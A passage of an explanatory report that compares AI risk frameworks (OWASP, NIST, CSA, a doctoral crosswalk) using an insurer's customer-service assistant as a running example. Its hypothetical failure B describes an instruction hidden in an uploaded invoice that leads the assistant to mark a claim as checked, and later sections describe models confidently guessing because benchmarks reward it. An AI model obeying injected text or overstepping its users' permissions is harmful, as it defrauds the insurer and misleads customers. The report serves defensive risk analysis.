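| B: hidden instruction | Prompt injection | Excessive agency, because the assistant can mark a claim as checked |
| C: outdated excess | Misinformation | None |

Under OWASP's definition, failure B is prompt injection whether the customer or the repair shop wrote the hidden line, so the insurer can classify it before knowing who was responsible. The NIST taxonomy does not always allow this. OWASP's definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, so it also fits the accidental disclosure of a discount list that Russinovich and colleagues describe.

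The Japanese column *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (NTTデータ先端技術, 2026) quotes a passage from the 2026 edition that closely resembles failure B. In the passage, an attacker plants text in a trusted channel that requires few permissions, such as a support ticket. The model then uses its own, higher permissions to do something the attacker could not do directly. In failure B, neither the customer nor the repair shop can mark a claim as checked, but the assistant can.

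The list has no entry for distribution shift. Failure C counts as misinformation only because it produces a credible wrong answer. It isn't data poisoning, since no adversary corrupted the document store, and it isn't a vector weakness, since the search found the document it was supposed to find. When customers begin to ask about electric bicycles, which the assistant knows less about, nothing on the list applies until the assistant gives a wrong answer. An insurer that planned its monitoring from this list alone could easily forget to track changes in its customers' questions or its own terms.

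Failures A and C also share an entry, although they need different remedies. If the insurer records 40 cases of misinformation in a year, it cannot tell from that total whether to stop the assistant from guessing or to update its documents.

### Controls against misinformation

OWASP attaches safeguards to each entry, and an appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten entries to nine other frameworks, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The 2025 entry on misinformation lists eight kinds of safeguard. One of them, secure coding practice, concerns faulty code suggestions and has little bearing on a customer-service assistant. The others would affect failures A and C as follows:

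| Safeguard in the 2025 entry | A: invented refund rule | C: outdated excess |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents for the model | Already in place, but no passage covers the seventh week | Already in place, but it supplies the old wording |
| Fine-tuning | Could teach the assistant to admit that it has no information | Harmful if the training answers are old |
| Cross-checking and human review | Works if the reviewer looks up the rule | Works only if the reviewer uses the new terms |
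| Automatic validation | Catches the rule if it compares the reply with the policy text | Works only with the new terms |
| Warnings, labels and user training | The customer may still believe the answer | The customer may still believe the answer |

The entry presents retrieval as a way to reduce the risk of hallucination, but the insurance assistant retrieves documents and fails anyway. Retrieval helps only when the store contains an answer that is still correct.

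The 2026 recommendations that Infosecurity Magazine reports come closer to solving both problems. They call for grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. Requiring current sources is the closest the reported advice comes to addressing distribution shift. The insurer could give every document an expiry date and have the software refuse to quote the old excess after 31 December. Verifying claims before acting would stop the assistant from issuing a refund under the 60-day rule, which does not exist in the policy terms.

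### Limiting what a fooled model can damage

For prompt injection, OWASP, like NIST, advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to follow the wrong instructions. Designers should therefore restrict what the model is allowed to do and what its outputs can reach. The 2026 edition tells them to give up on making the model impossible to fool and instead to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can do no serious damage.

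The entry on excessive agency gives three things to restrict. The assistant has excessive functionality if a tool for reading invoices can also delete them, excessive permissions if it can change claims when it only needs to read them, and excessive autonomy if it can do something irreversible without a person's approval. Constantin lists four measures that Wilson recommends:

- Tools that can only read, in place of general-purpose connections.
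- Requests that run with the user's own limited permissions.
- A program between the model and other systems that enforces the organisation's rules.
- Human approval for anything that is hard to reverse.

The second measure alone would prevent failure B. A customer has no permission to mark her claim as checked, so an assistant working with her permissions could not do it either, whatever instructions the invoice contained. Constantin notes that Wilson works for a security company, Exabeam, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But this measure requires only ordinary access control, not a special product.

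The 2026 edition also cites a check that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". HackerDNA explains that an agent is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate externally. Removing any one of these blocks the most damaging route for stealing data. It may not prevent failure B, though, because the hidden line makes the assistant change a record, which requires no private data. An insurer that only cut off the assistant's access to private files could still pay the false claim.

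Containment is also less useful against misinformation that a person reads. Eric sorts the ten entries by the safeguards they need and finds that limits on access and checks at the output's destination mainly help with six. Misinformation is not among them, because it can do harm without any permissions or tools. Limiting the assistant's permissions does not help a customer who has cancelled her policy because of the 60-day rule, so the insurer needs to check the reply before she sees it.

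Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but expects companies to misread it as a call for more gates and approval steps. An agent produces new behaviour each time it runs, so he thinks nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt, and he argues that restricting agents makes them worse at repairing their own security gaps.

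Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, answers part of this objection. A model's permissions can be predictable even if its behaviour isn't. The insurer doesn't have to foresee every instruction someone might hide in an invoice if the assistant has no way to mark a claim as checked. Maccherone's warning applies better to human approval. A clerk who has to approve 300 claims a day may stop reading them, so the insurer would do better to keep human approval for large payments and use fixed permissions for the rest. Fast feedback is more useful against failure C, where the assistant stays within its permissions and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint.

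## The NIST generative AI profile and its actions against confabulation

OWASP's list classifies Failure A as misinformation, and NIST's attack taxonomy does not include it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) gives it a separate class, confabulation, and links that class to numbered actions. A profile applies the general framework, which has the same main title and dates from January 2023, to one technology or setting. Organisations use the profile voluntarily.

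NIST published the profile in July 2024 and said that future revisions would add risks and actions. In March 2026, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1*, which matches the profile's entries to a general catalogue of controls, still referred to the original document. NIST has also drafted a framework for AI cybersecurity and planned guidelines for organisations that adapt or use generative AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

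### Twelve risks

The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST limited the list to risks for which there was evidence in 2024, and suggests one way of grouping them:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks | Confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; data privacy; value chain and component integration; harmful bias and homogenisation |
| Misuse by people | Information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; data privacy; human-AI configuration; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; information security |
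| Risks to society or the environment | Data privacy; environmental impacts; intellectual property |

"Human-AI configuration" includes people relying too much on a system, and "information integrity" concerns whether people can trust the information in circulation. Neither category fits well under misuse. A customer who believes the 60-day refund rule has not misused the system, and NIST notes that confabulation can spread misinformation unintentionally.

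NIST labels some risks by their outcome, some by their source and some by what they affect, so a single event can involve several risks. For example, an assistant that invents a refund rule has confabulated. If the customer repeats the rule to her neighbours, it is also a problem of information integrity, and if she cancels her insurance policy because of it, it is also a problem of human-AI configuration.

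### What counts as confabulation

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts earlier output in the same context. NIST adds that a false answer may come with invented reasoning or citations, which make people more likely to trust it.

Some cases remain unclear. If the assistant names the correct ombudsman but no supplied passage mentions one, the answer is true and contradicts nothing, but it "diverges" from the input if additions count as divergence. An assistant that wrote "I think it's 60 days, but please check" would be just as wrong about the refund, but arguably would not have stated the error confidently.

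### Numbered actions and their tags

The profile suggests 212 actions under the framework's four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, map covers the system's context and risks, measure covers testing and tracking, and manage covers the response. In the identifier GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for govern, "1.3" is a subcategory of the general framework, and "002" marks the second action under it. Each action has tags for the risks it addresses. Eighteen have the tag "Confabulation":

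| Function | Prefix | Actions | Tagged "Confabulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | GV | 58 | 3 |
| Map | MP | 39 | 0 |
| Measure | MS | 72 | 10 |
| Manage | MG | 43 | 5 |

Four of these show how the insurer could get from the definition to a working procedure:

- GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum performance thresholds as part of the decision to release a system. The insurer might refuse to release the assistant if more than one in 200 test replies contains an invented rule about money.
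- MS-2.5-003 calls for staff to verify the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and in use. If the assistant cites a clause for the 60-day rule, a reviewer looks for that clause and finds that it does not exist.
- MS-4.2-002 calls for evaluation in real-world scenarios, which could include a customer asking about the seventh week.
- MG-4.3-002 calls for procedures to record errors, near misses and negative impacts, so that failure A enters a log and can inform the next review of the thresholds.

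These steps would help the insurer find and count invented rules, but a reply could still reach a customer before anyone checked it. The actions that deal most directly with false statements lack the "Confabulation" tag. MP-2.3-003 calls for fact-checking generated information, and MS-2.5-005 calls for verifying that the data used for fine-tuning or retrieval is grounded. Both have only the tag "Information Integrity". MG-3.2-005, which recommends filters against false content among other things, also lacks the confabulation tag. An insurer that searched the profile only for "Confabulation" would find thresholds, tests and logs but miss the main checks on content.

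### Placing failures A, B and C

| Failure | Risk in the profile | Most relevant actions |
|---|---|---|
| A: invented refund rule | Confabulation | The four above, and MP-2.3-003 on fact-checking |
| B: hidden instruction | Information security | MS-2.7-007 on red teaming, which names prompt injection |
| C: outdated excess | Confabulation by the definition's wording; information integrity by the cause | MP-2.3-002 on reviewing the accuracy and relevance of data |

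NIST includes direct and indirect prompt injection in the same risk, so the insurer can classify failure B without knowing who wrote the hidden line. But the suggested actions mostly involve testing and monitoring the system's security, and none specifically covers removing the assistant's permission to mark a claim as checked.

Failure C has no class of its own. The answer of €250 meets the definition of confabulation because it is confident and false. However, NIST attributes confabulation to how models predict text, and here the assistant correctly repeated an old document. NIST's description of information integrity fits the cause better. Under that description, trustworthy information creates reasonable expectations "about when its validity may expire", and the insurer's old wording had no expiry date.

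The tags again don't reliably identify the remedy. MP-2.3-002 could lead the insurer to the old document, but it is tagged with harmful bias and intellectual property. GV-6.2-007 mentions drift and decay, but only as issues to address in a supplier's contract. MP-4.1-008 calls for a warning when people use a system in a new domain. That would help when customers start asking about electric bicycles, but not when the answer to a familiar question changes.

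### Errors that follow from the statistics of training

To choose among controls, the insurer also needs to know why a model invents rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) trace the problem to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, often to reduce hallucination. The paper shows that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

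Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge by accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements. The judge then faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. The model's own error rate is at least

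2 · (the judge's error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that the judge would accept and the share of the model's own output that the judge would accept.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts a false statement only if the model gives that statement a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes generate it. It rejects a valid statement only if the model gives that statement too little probability. A well-calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other unlikely statements, most of which are false because false statements far outnumber valid ones. Both kinds of mistake therefore imply that the model generates false statements. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the test.

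For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If the judge gets 10% of the test wrong and δ is zero, at least 19% of the model's answers must be false.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were not close to zero, the model could predict its training text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold, and training is designed to find such improvements. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid errors but model the text very poorly.

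The judge does worst on facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from many examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species.

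The exact bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate from 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, the correction is only 1.5 points and the guaranteed rate is about 18%. The simple rule therefore works best for very large training sets, which language models have.

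An insurer's refund period is arbitrary, like a birthday, and 30, 45 and 60 days all sound plausible. General training text may contain the terms of many insurers, but the assistant could not infer from patterns in that text which period this insurer chose.

Other errors have different causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. This suggests a limitation of DeepSeek-V3 rather than a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues also list distribution shift and falsehoods in the training data as causes.

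### Scoring that rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

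Suppose two versions of the insurance assistant are tested on 100 questions. Both answer the same 80 correctly. On the other 20, one version abstains, while the other guesses and is right 30% of the time. The version that abstains scores 80, and the one that guesses scores 86 despite giving 14 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected score is

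*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) gives *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.)

| Probability that the answer is correct | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
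| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under this rule, the cautious assistant still scores 80. The guessing one loses 42 points for its 14 errors and scores 44.

Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm varies between applications. An insurer has only one application to consider. If a correct reply saves €10 of staff time and a wrong one costs €30 on average, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong reply costs €90, the threshold rises to 90%.

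The profile's action MS-2.3-001, which has the confabulation tag, suggests considering a model's benchmark results before fine-tuning it or adding retrieval. An insurer that chose a model by benchmark accuracy alone might pick the one that guesses most. MS-2.13-001 offers some protection because it involves checking whether a metric measures what its users want to know.

The proposed remedy is based on an argument about incentives and is still untested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The remedy also depends on a model having a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training.

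### Evidence on the main controls

Hallucination rates vary so much between tasks that a single figure is of little use. Russinovich and colleagues report rates from 2% for some models on short summaries to 50% on complex tasks and in fields such as law and healthcare. In one study they cite, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28.6% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 39.6% when answering questions about medical documents. The comparison shows that a better model can help, but both models are now several generations old, so the figures reveal little about today's rates.

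Retrieval is the most established control. Russinovich and colleagues find it promising for facts that a model has not learned, especially when combined with fine-tuning, but note that the benefit depends on the task and how developers implement it. Kalai and colleagues explain that if the search finds no clear answer, a model that has learned to guess will still guess, as in failure A. Retrieval also doesn't prevent mistakes in counting or calculation.

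Abstention addresses searches that return nothing, but models differ greatly in how well they abstain, as Jung and Gonen's test on non-existent concepts showed. The models also did worse when a question assumed the concept existed, as in "How do I claim my 60-day refund?" The insurer should therefore test abstention with questions that contain false assumptions. It should also record how many answerable questions the assistant declines, because an assistant can avoid inventing rules by abstaining too often to be useful.

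The insurer can check whether the assistant abstains when it should without seeing the model's internal probabilities. For example, the insurer could tell the assistant to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, then check the answers it gives. If only 60% are correct, the assistant is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues call the desired behaviour "behavioral calibration" and suggest comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. They leave open whether existing models behave this way.

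Another control checks a reply before anyone acts on it. Russinovich and colleagues describe systems that compare claims with reliable sources, systems that correct errors step by step, and methods that combine several models or several runs of one model. One study they cite found that, for summaries, combining several detection measures worked better than using one alone.

Even a good checker can produce many false alarms when most replies are correct. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 replies, 40 of them false. A checker that catches 80% of the false replies and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones would give:

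| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False replies | 32 | 8 |
| Correct replies | 48 | 912 |

Staff who review the 80 flagged replies would find that 60% were correct. Eight false replies would still reach customers unless somebody also checked a sample of the unflagged ones.

Russinovich and colleagues consider expert review one of the most reliable controls for critical uses, but cite evidence of its weaknesses. In one study, people tended to trust an AI's responses, even wrong ones. In another, people in an emergency followed a robot's directions although they had just seen it perform badly. Reviewers also tire, and experts can become complacent in tasks that require sustained attention. Asking clerks to look up the relevant clause before they see the assistant's answer would make their judgement more independent.

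These controls are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* concludes that no widely accepted metric or dataset captures every aspect of hallucination. The insurer can avoid part of this problem by running the same few hundred questions with each control on and off, and recording false replies, refused questions and staff time separately.

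### The dispute over the term

NIST calls confabulation "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the same statistical prediction can produce accurate or inaccurate output. Russinovich and colleagues likewise describe hallucination as intrinsic to the models and see no simple fix. On this view, an assistant that invents a refund rule is using the same process it uses to state a real one, rather than suffering a separate malfunction.

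*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions can't be answered. The research paper's extreme example of a system that never hallucinates is a database of fixed questions and answers, with a calculator, that replies "I don't know" to everything else.

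Much of this disagreement is about what people are willing to give up for fewer errors. The lower bound on errors applies to well-calibrated models after pretraining, and a finished product can make fewer errors by refusing more questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. An insurer could accept an assistant that answers only from approved text, but a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot would find that limit much harder to accept.

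Confabulation is a useful class of outcomes even if the same mechanism also produces correct answers. The insurer has good reason to count late payments, although the same payment system produces punctual ones. Likewise, it can use the confabulation class to decide what to count and limit, but not to identify a component to repair.

NIST observes that users may want invented content in images, audio and video, so the problem mostly concerns false statements in text. Purpose matters in text too, since an invented 60-day rule would be harmless in a fictional case for training new staff. NIST prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination" partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" only partly avoids this problem, because psychiatrists use it for false memories that a patient sincerely believes.

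Researchers also use both words in narrower senses. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that are arbitrary or change from one attempt to the next. An example from Kalai and colleagues fits this description. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates.

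*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that defines a fact as any statement the source texts could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. If the source is the insurer's document store, the outdated €250 counts as a fact, and the correct answer of €500 would be a hallucination.

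The choice of definition therefore changes what the insurer counts:

| Definition | A: invented refund rule | C: outdated excess | Correct ombudsman, not in the supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident falsehood, or divergence from the input | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Plausible falsehood | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statement absent from the source | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arbitrary answer that changes between attempts | Only if the period changes | No | Only if the name changes |

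If an insurer bought a detector based on the last definition, its reported confabulation rate could fall to zero while the assistant kept quoting the old excess to every customer who asked.

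## Tables that assign security controls to threats

NIST's generative AI profile suggests actions for each risk, but many companies already choose their safeguards from a general catalogue of security controls. A crosswalk is a table that matches the classes of one framework with the classes or controls of another. The insurer can use one to look up a threat such as prompt injection and find controls that its security staff already know how to run.

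To turn a threat into a duty, the table also has to settle who runs the control and how anyone can tell that it works. For failure B, a complete row could be:

| Threat | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in an uploaded file | The assistant's account cannot change the status of a claim | The team that runs the claims system | The system rejects all 200 changes that testers attempt from that account |

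The 200 rejected attempts are the strongest evidence because they show that the limit on the assistant's permissions holds. A copy of the settings shows only that somebody set the limit, and a written policy shows only that somebody intended to set it.

### Seventeen threats matched to a government catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) groups its controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control. It covers human errors, natural disasters and structural failures as well as attacks. It considers each control's functionality (how strong the protection is) and assurance (how much confidence one can have in it).

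In the first chapter of a 2026 doctoral thesis, Maloyan sorts 17 threats to language models into six groups and matches each threat with control families from SP 800-53:

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Data and model integrity | Data poisoning; backdoors; adversarial examples |
| Confidentiality | Reconstructing training data from outputs; finding out whether a text was in the training data; extracting training data word for word; disclosing sensitive information |
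| Availability | Denial of service |
| Governance and control | Prompt injection; jailbreaking; insecure output handling; supply chain; insecure plugins; model theft; evading detection |
| Ethics and fairness | Amplifying bias |
| Reliability and reproducibility | Different answers to the same input |

The matches consist of codes, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know the catalogue. Three of the rows in plain words:

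| Threat | Codes | Meaning | Possible use by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | SI-10, AC-6, AC-3 | Validate input; grant the fewest permissions needed; enforce them | Scan uploads for invisible text; stop the assistant from marking claims as checked |
| Adversarial examples | SI-4, SI-10, AT-2 | Monitor the system; validate input; train staff | Look for bursts of nearly identical messages; teach clerks what an attack looks like |
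| Reproducibility | CM-6, SI-2 | Fix and record settings; find and repair flaws | Keep the same model version and reduce the randomness in how it chooses tokens |

In the prompt injection row, the two access controls are more useful than input validation because they limit the damage even if the model follows the hidden instruction in the invoice. Validation works best when valid input has a definite form, such as a date or a policy number. An invoice can contain almost any sentence, so the software has no simple rule for rejecting that instruction.

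Some other matches are weak. For jailbreaking, Maloyan includes SI-7, which protects software and data from unauthorised changes, although a jailbreak leaves the software unchanged. The row for bias includes SI-19, which removes people's identities from data. That may help with privacy, but it doesn't measure whether the assistant treats two groups of customers differently. Maloyan says organisations should choose specific controls through their own risk assessments. The table has no columns for owners or evidence.

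The table has no row for hallucination or distribution shift. Failure A would fit under reproducibility if the assistant promised 30 days on one attempt and 60 on the next, but not if it always promised 60. Failure C would not fit there either, because it is perfectly reproducible.

The same chapter also maps threats to OWASP's 2023 list, where the closest entry is "Overreliance". Maloyan matches that entry with adversarial examples, bias and reproducibility. An insurer that looked up the SP 800-53 controls for those three threats would find monitoring, staff training and configuration settings, but no control that compares a reply with the policy text.

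SP 800-53 contains suitable controls. SI-15 covers checking that a program's output is consistent with what it should contain, so the insurer could use it to check refund promises against the policy terms. CM-3 covers controlling changes to a system, and the insurer could use it to require that new terms be in the document store before anyone publishes them. The gap is therefore in the crosswalk, and the insurer could fill it by adding two rows.

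### A risk formula that starts from an attack

A crosswalk can leave an organisation with more controls than it can afford, so it also needs a way to rank them. Maloyan defines the risk from a type of attack *a* as

Risk(*a*) = Σ P(*v* | *a*) · Impact(*v*)

The sum covers every vulnerability *v* that the attack can exploit. P(*v* | *a*) is the probability that the attack exploits *v*, and Impact(*v*) is the damage that would follow.

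Suppose a doctored invoice can exploit two vulnerabilities in the insurance assistant:

| Vulnerability | Probability | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can mark a claim as checked | 10% | €3,000 | €300 |
| The assistant can look up other customers' files and reveal them | 2% | €40,000 | €800 |
| Total risk per invoice | | | €1,100 |

The leak is five times less likely than the false claim but accounts for most of the risk. Maloyan also defines a measure of robustness to attack, which uses only the most likely way for each attack to succeed. Here that way has a 10% chance of success, so robustness is 90%. Cutting off access to other customers' files would reduce the risk from €1,100 to €300 without changing the robustness score. Taking away the permission to mark claims would raise the score to 98% but leave €800 of the risk. An insurer that could make only one of these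 changes would do better to cut off access to the files, because that reduces the risk more.

The result depends on how the insurer measures impact. Maloyan suggests CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. If the false claim scored 6 and the leak 9, the products would be 0.60 and 0.18. The false claim would then appear to be the larger risk, because a ten-point scale cannot show that the loss from the leak is 13 times as large.

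The sum can also count the same loss twice. An assessor might list "the model obeys instructions in files" and "the assistant can mark claims" as two vulnerabilities, although Failure B needs both and costs €3,000 only once. If each has a 10% chance of exploitation, the formula gives €600 instead of €300.

Every probability in the formula is conditional on an attack. Failures A and C involve no attack *a*, so they add nothing to the total, however much they cost. Replacing the attack with an ordinary event solves this. If 200 customers a month ask about cancelling late, the assistant invents a rule 5% of the time, and each invented rule costs €90, the expected loss is €900 a month. This is close to the expected loss from one doctored invoice a month, so leaving out invented rules could seriously distort the insurer's priorities.

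### Repairing root vulnerabilities first

Maloyan proposes a second way to set priorities, based on how vulnerabilities depend on each other. An assessor draws a graph with an arrow from one vulnerability to another whenever the first causes the second or makes it exploitable. A vulnerability with no arrow leading to it is a root, and Maloyan proposes that the organisation repair roots first.

In the insurance assistant, the root cause might be that uploaded text and the developers' instructions reach the model through the same channel. Arrows lead from there to the false claim and to the leak of other customers' files. If both arise only through uploads, separating the two kinds of text would prevent both. But if a customer could also get someone else's file by asking for it in the chat, the leak would have a second root cause that needs its own fix.

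Some graphs contain loops. For example, if the assistant writes notes about each customer and reads them in the next conversation, a planted instruction could make it write a harmful note, which it would later obey and copy into further notes. Maloyan gives priority to loops that no outside vulnerability leads into, and points out that repairing one vulnerability in a loop breaks the loop.

The rule does not account for how hard a repair is. This omission is serious for prompt injection because nobody knows how to make a model reliably separate instructions from data. An insurer that followed the rule strictly would start with the most difficult repair, even though removing one permission would prevent the false claim immediately.

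### Hallucination among the Cloud Security Alliance's threats

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit organisation, published a threat taxonomy first and a catalogue of controls a year later. Burke, Capotondi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*, define nine categories:

- model manipulation
- data poisoning
- sensitive data disclosure
- model theft
- model failure or malfunctioning
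- insecure supply chain
- insecure apps or plugins
- denial of service
- loss of governance or compliance

Hallucination falls under model failure, which is defined as covering "software bugs, hardware failures, hallucinations, or operational errors". Failure A therefore fits this category even though nobody attacked the assistant. Model manipulation covers attempts to make a model produce inaccurate or misleading results, including direct and indirect prompt injection, so failure B belongs there regardless of who wrote the hidden line.

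None of the nine definitions mentions drift. Burke and colleagues mention concept drift elsewhere in the document, in a part on the life cycle of a language-model service, and say that re-training can help with it. For failure C, re-training alone would not be enough, because the assistant would still find the old wording in the document store. The failure fits best under model failure, as an operational error. It fits less well under data poisoning, whose definition includes unintentional errors in training data, because the insurer's document was correct when written and the assistant reads it during use.

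"Data cards", another of the taxonomy's recommendations, would help more with failure C. They record where each dataset came from and who owns it, and Burke and colleagues say that organisations should update them as the data changes. A card for the policy terms could name the employee who has to replace those terms on 1 January.

The categories include accidents, but the advice on managing risk focuses on attackers. Burke and colleagues distinguish weaknesses, such as gaps in training data, from vulnerabilities, the specific instances that attackers can exploit. They then describe how to assess the likelihood and impact of attacks. An insurer that followed this advice literally would classify failure A correctly but would not estimate how often it happens.

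### One control and its five tags

CSA's catalogue of controls is the AI Controls Matrix. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes the first version, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 objectives, also in 18 domains. Each objective has five kinds of tag, including the nine threat categories, so a user can look up the controls for a threat or the threats a control addresses.

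One of the controls that Bregkou names is AIS-15, against prompt injection. The last column of this table applies the tags' definitions to the insurance assistant and does not reproduce the matrix's own entries:

| Tag | Options | AIS-15 in the insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | Specific to AI; shared by AI and cloud systems; specific to cloud systems | Specific to AI, because ordinary software does not take orders from an invoice |
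| Ownership | Providers of the cloud, the model, the orchestrated service or the application | Mainly the insurer, which built the application |
| Architecture | Physical, network, compute, storage, application and data layers | Application and data, where the upload enters the model's input |
| Life cycle | Preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery, retirement | Development for building the safeguard, evaluation for testing it, delivery for monitoring it |
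| Threat category | The nine categories | Model manipulation |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) has an ownership tag, which Maloyan's table lacks. The matrix defines five roles, including AI customer, and offers separate guidelines for each. The insurer has at least two of these roles. It is an application provider because it built the assistant, and an AI customer because it rents the model. The matrix uses "AI customer" to mean an organisation that uses AI services, not the policyholder who uploads an invoice.

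When two organisations share a control, each can rely on the other and leave a gap. The model's supplier may expect the insurer to filter uploads, while the insurer assumes that the supplier's safety training makes a filter unnecessary. A tag shows which kinds of organisation share a control, but the insurer still has to name a person responsible for it.

The threat tags can mislead readers looking for hallucination. The category that Burke and colleagues call "Model Failure/Malfunctioning" appears in Catteddu's list as "Service Failures", which suggests an outage. A manager who has not read the 2024 definitions could easily conclude that the matrix has no category for an assistant that is running normally but inventing refund rules.

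The controls may also cover less than the categories do. Burke and colleagues explain that the control objectives cover cybersecurity, and include safety, transparency and similar subjects only as far as they relate to it. A false statement about refunds has no obvious connection with cybersecurity, so even if failure A matches a category, there may be no control that would prevent it.

### Gaps between the matrix and other frameworks

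CSA also maps the matrix to other frameworks. For each of the 247 objectives, Bregkou reports whether the other framework covers it fully (no gap), partly or not at all (full gap):

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
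| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

A full gap can have a harmless explanation. Of the 104 full gaps for AIUC-1, 97 concern matters such as building security and staffing, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design. The other seven are specific to AI and include the prompt injection control AIS-15. Bregkou likewise expects large gaps with NIST's documents, because those documents describe risks and leave infrastructure security to catalogues such as SP 800-53.

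The 110 full gaps are matrix objectives with no counterpart in NIST's two documents. The figures do not show how many of NIST's suggested actions have no counterpart in the matrix. That number matters more for failure A, because NIST's profile includes an action on fact-checking generated information. Catteddu promised reverse mappings in 2025 to reveal such gaps. Until the insurer has one, it should look for the fact-checking action in the matrix itself instead of relying on the table.

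### NIST's overlays for AI systems

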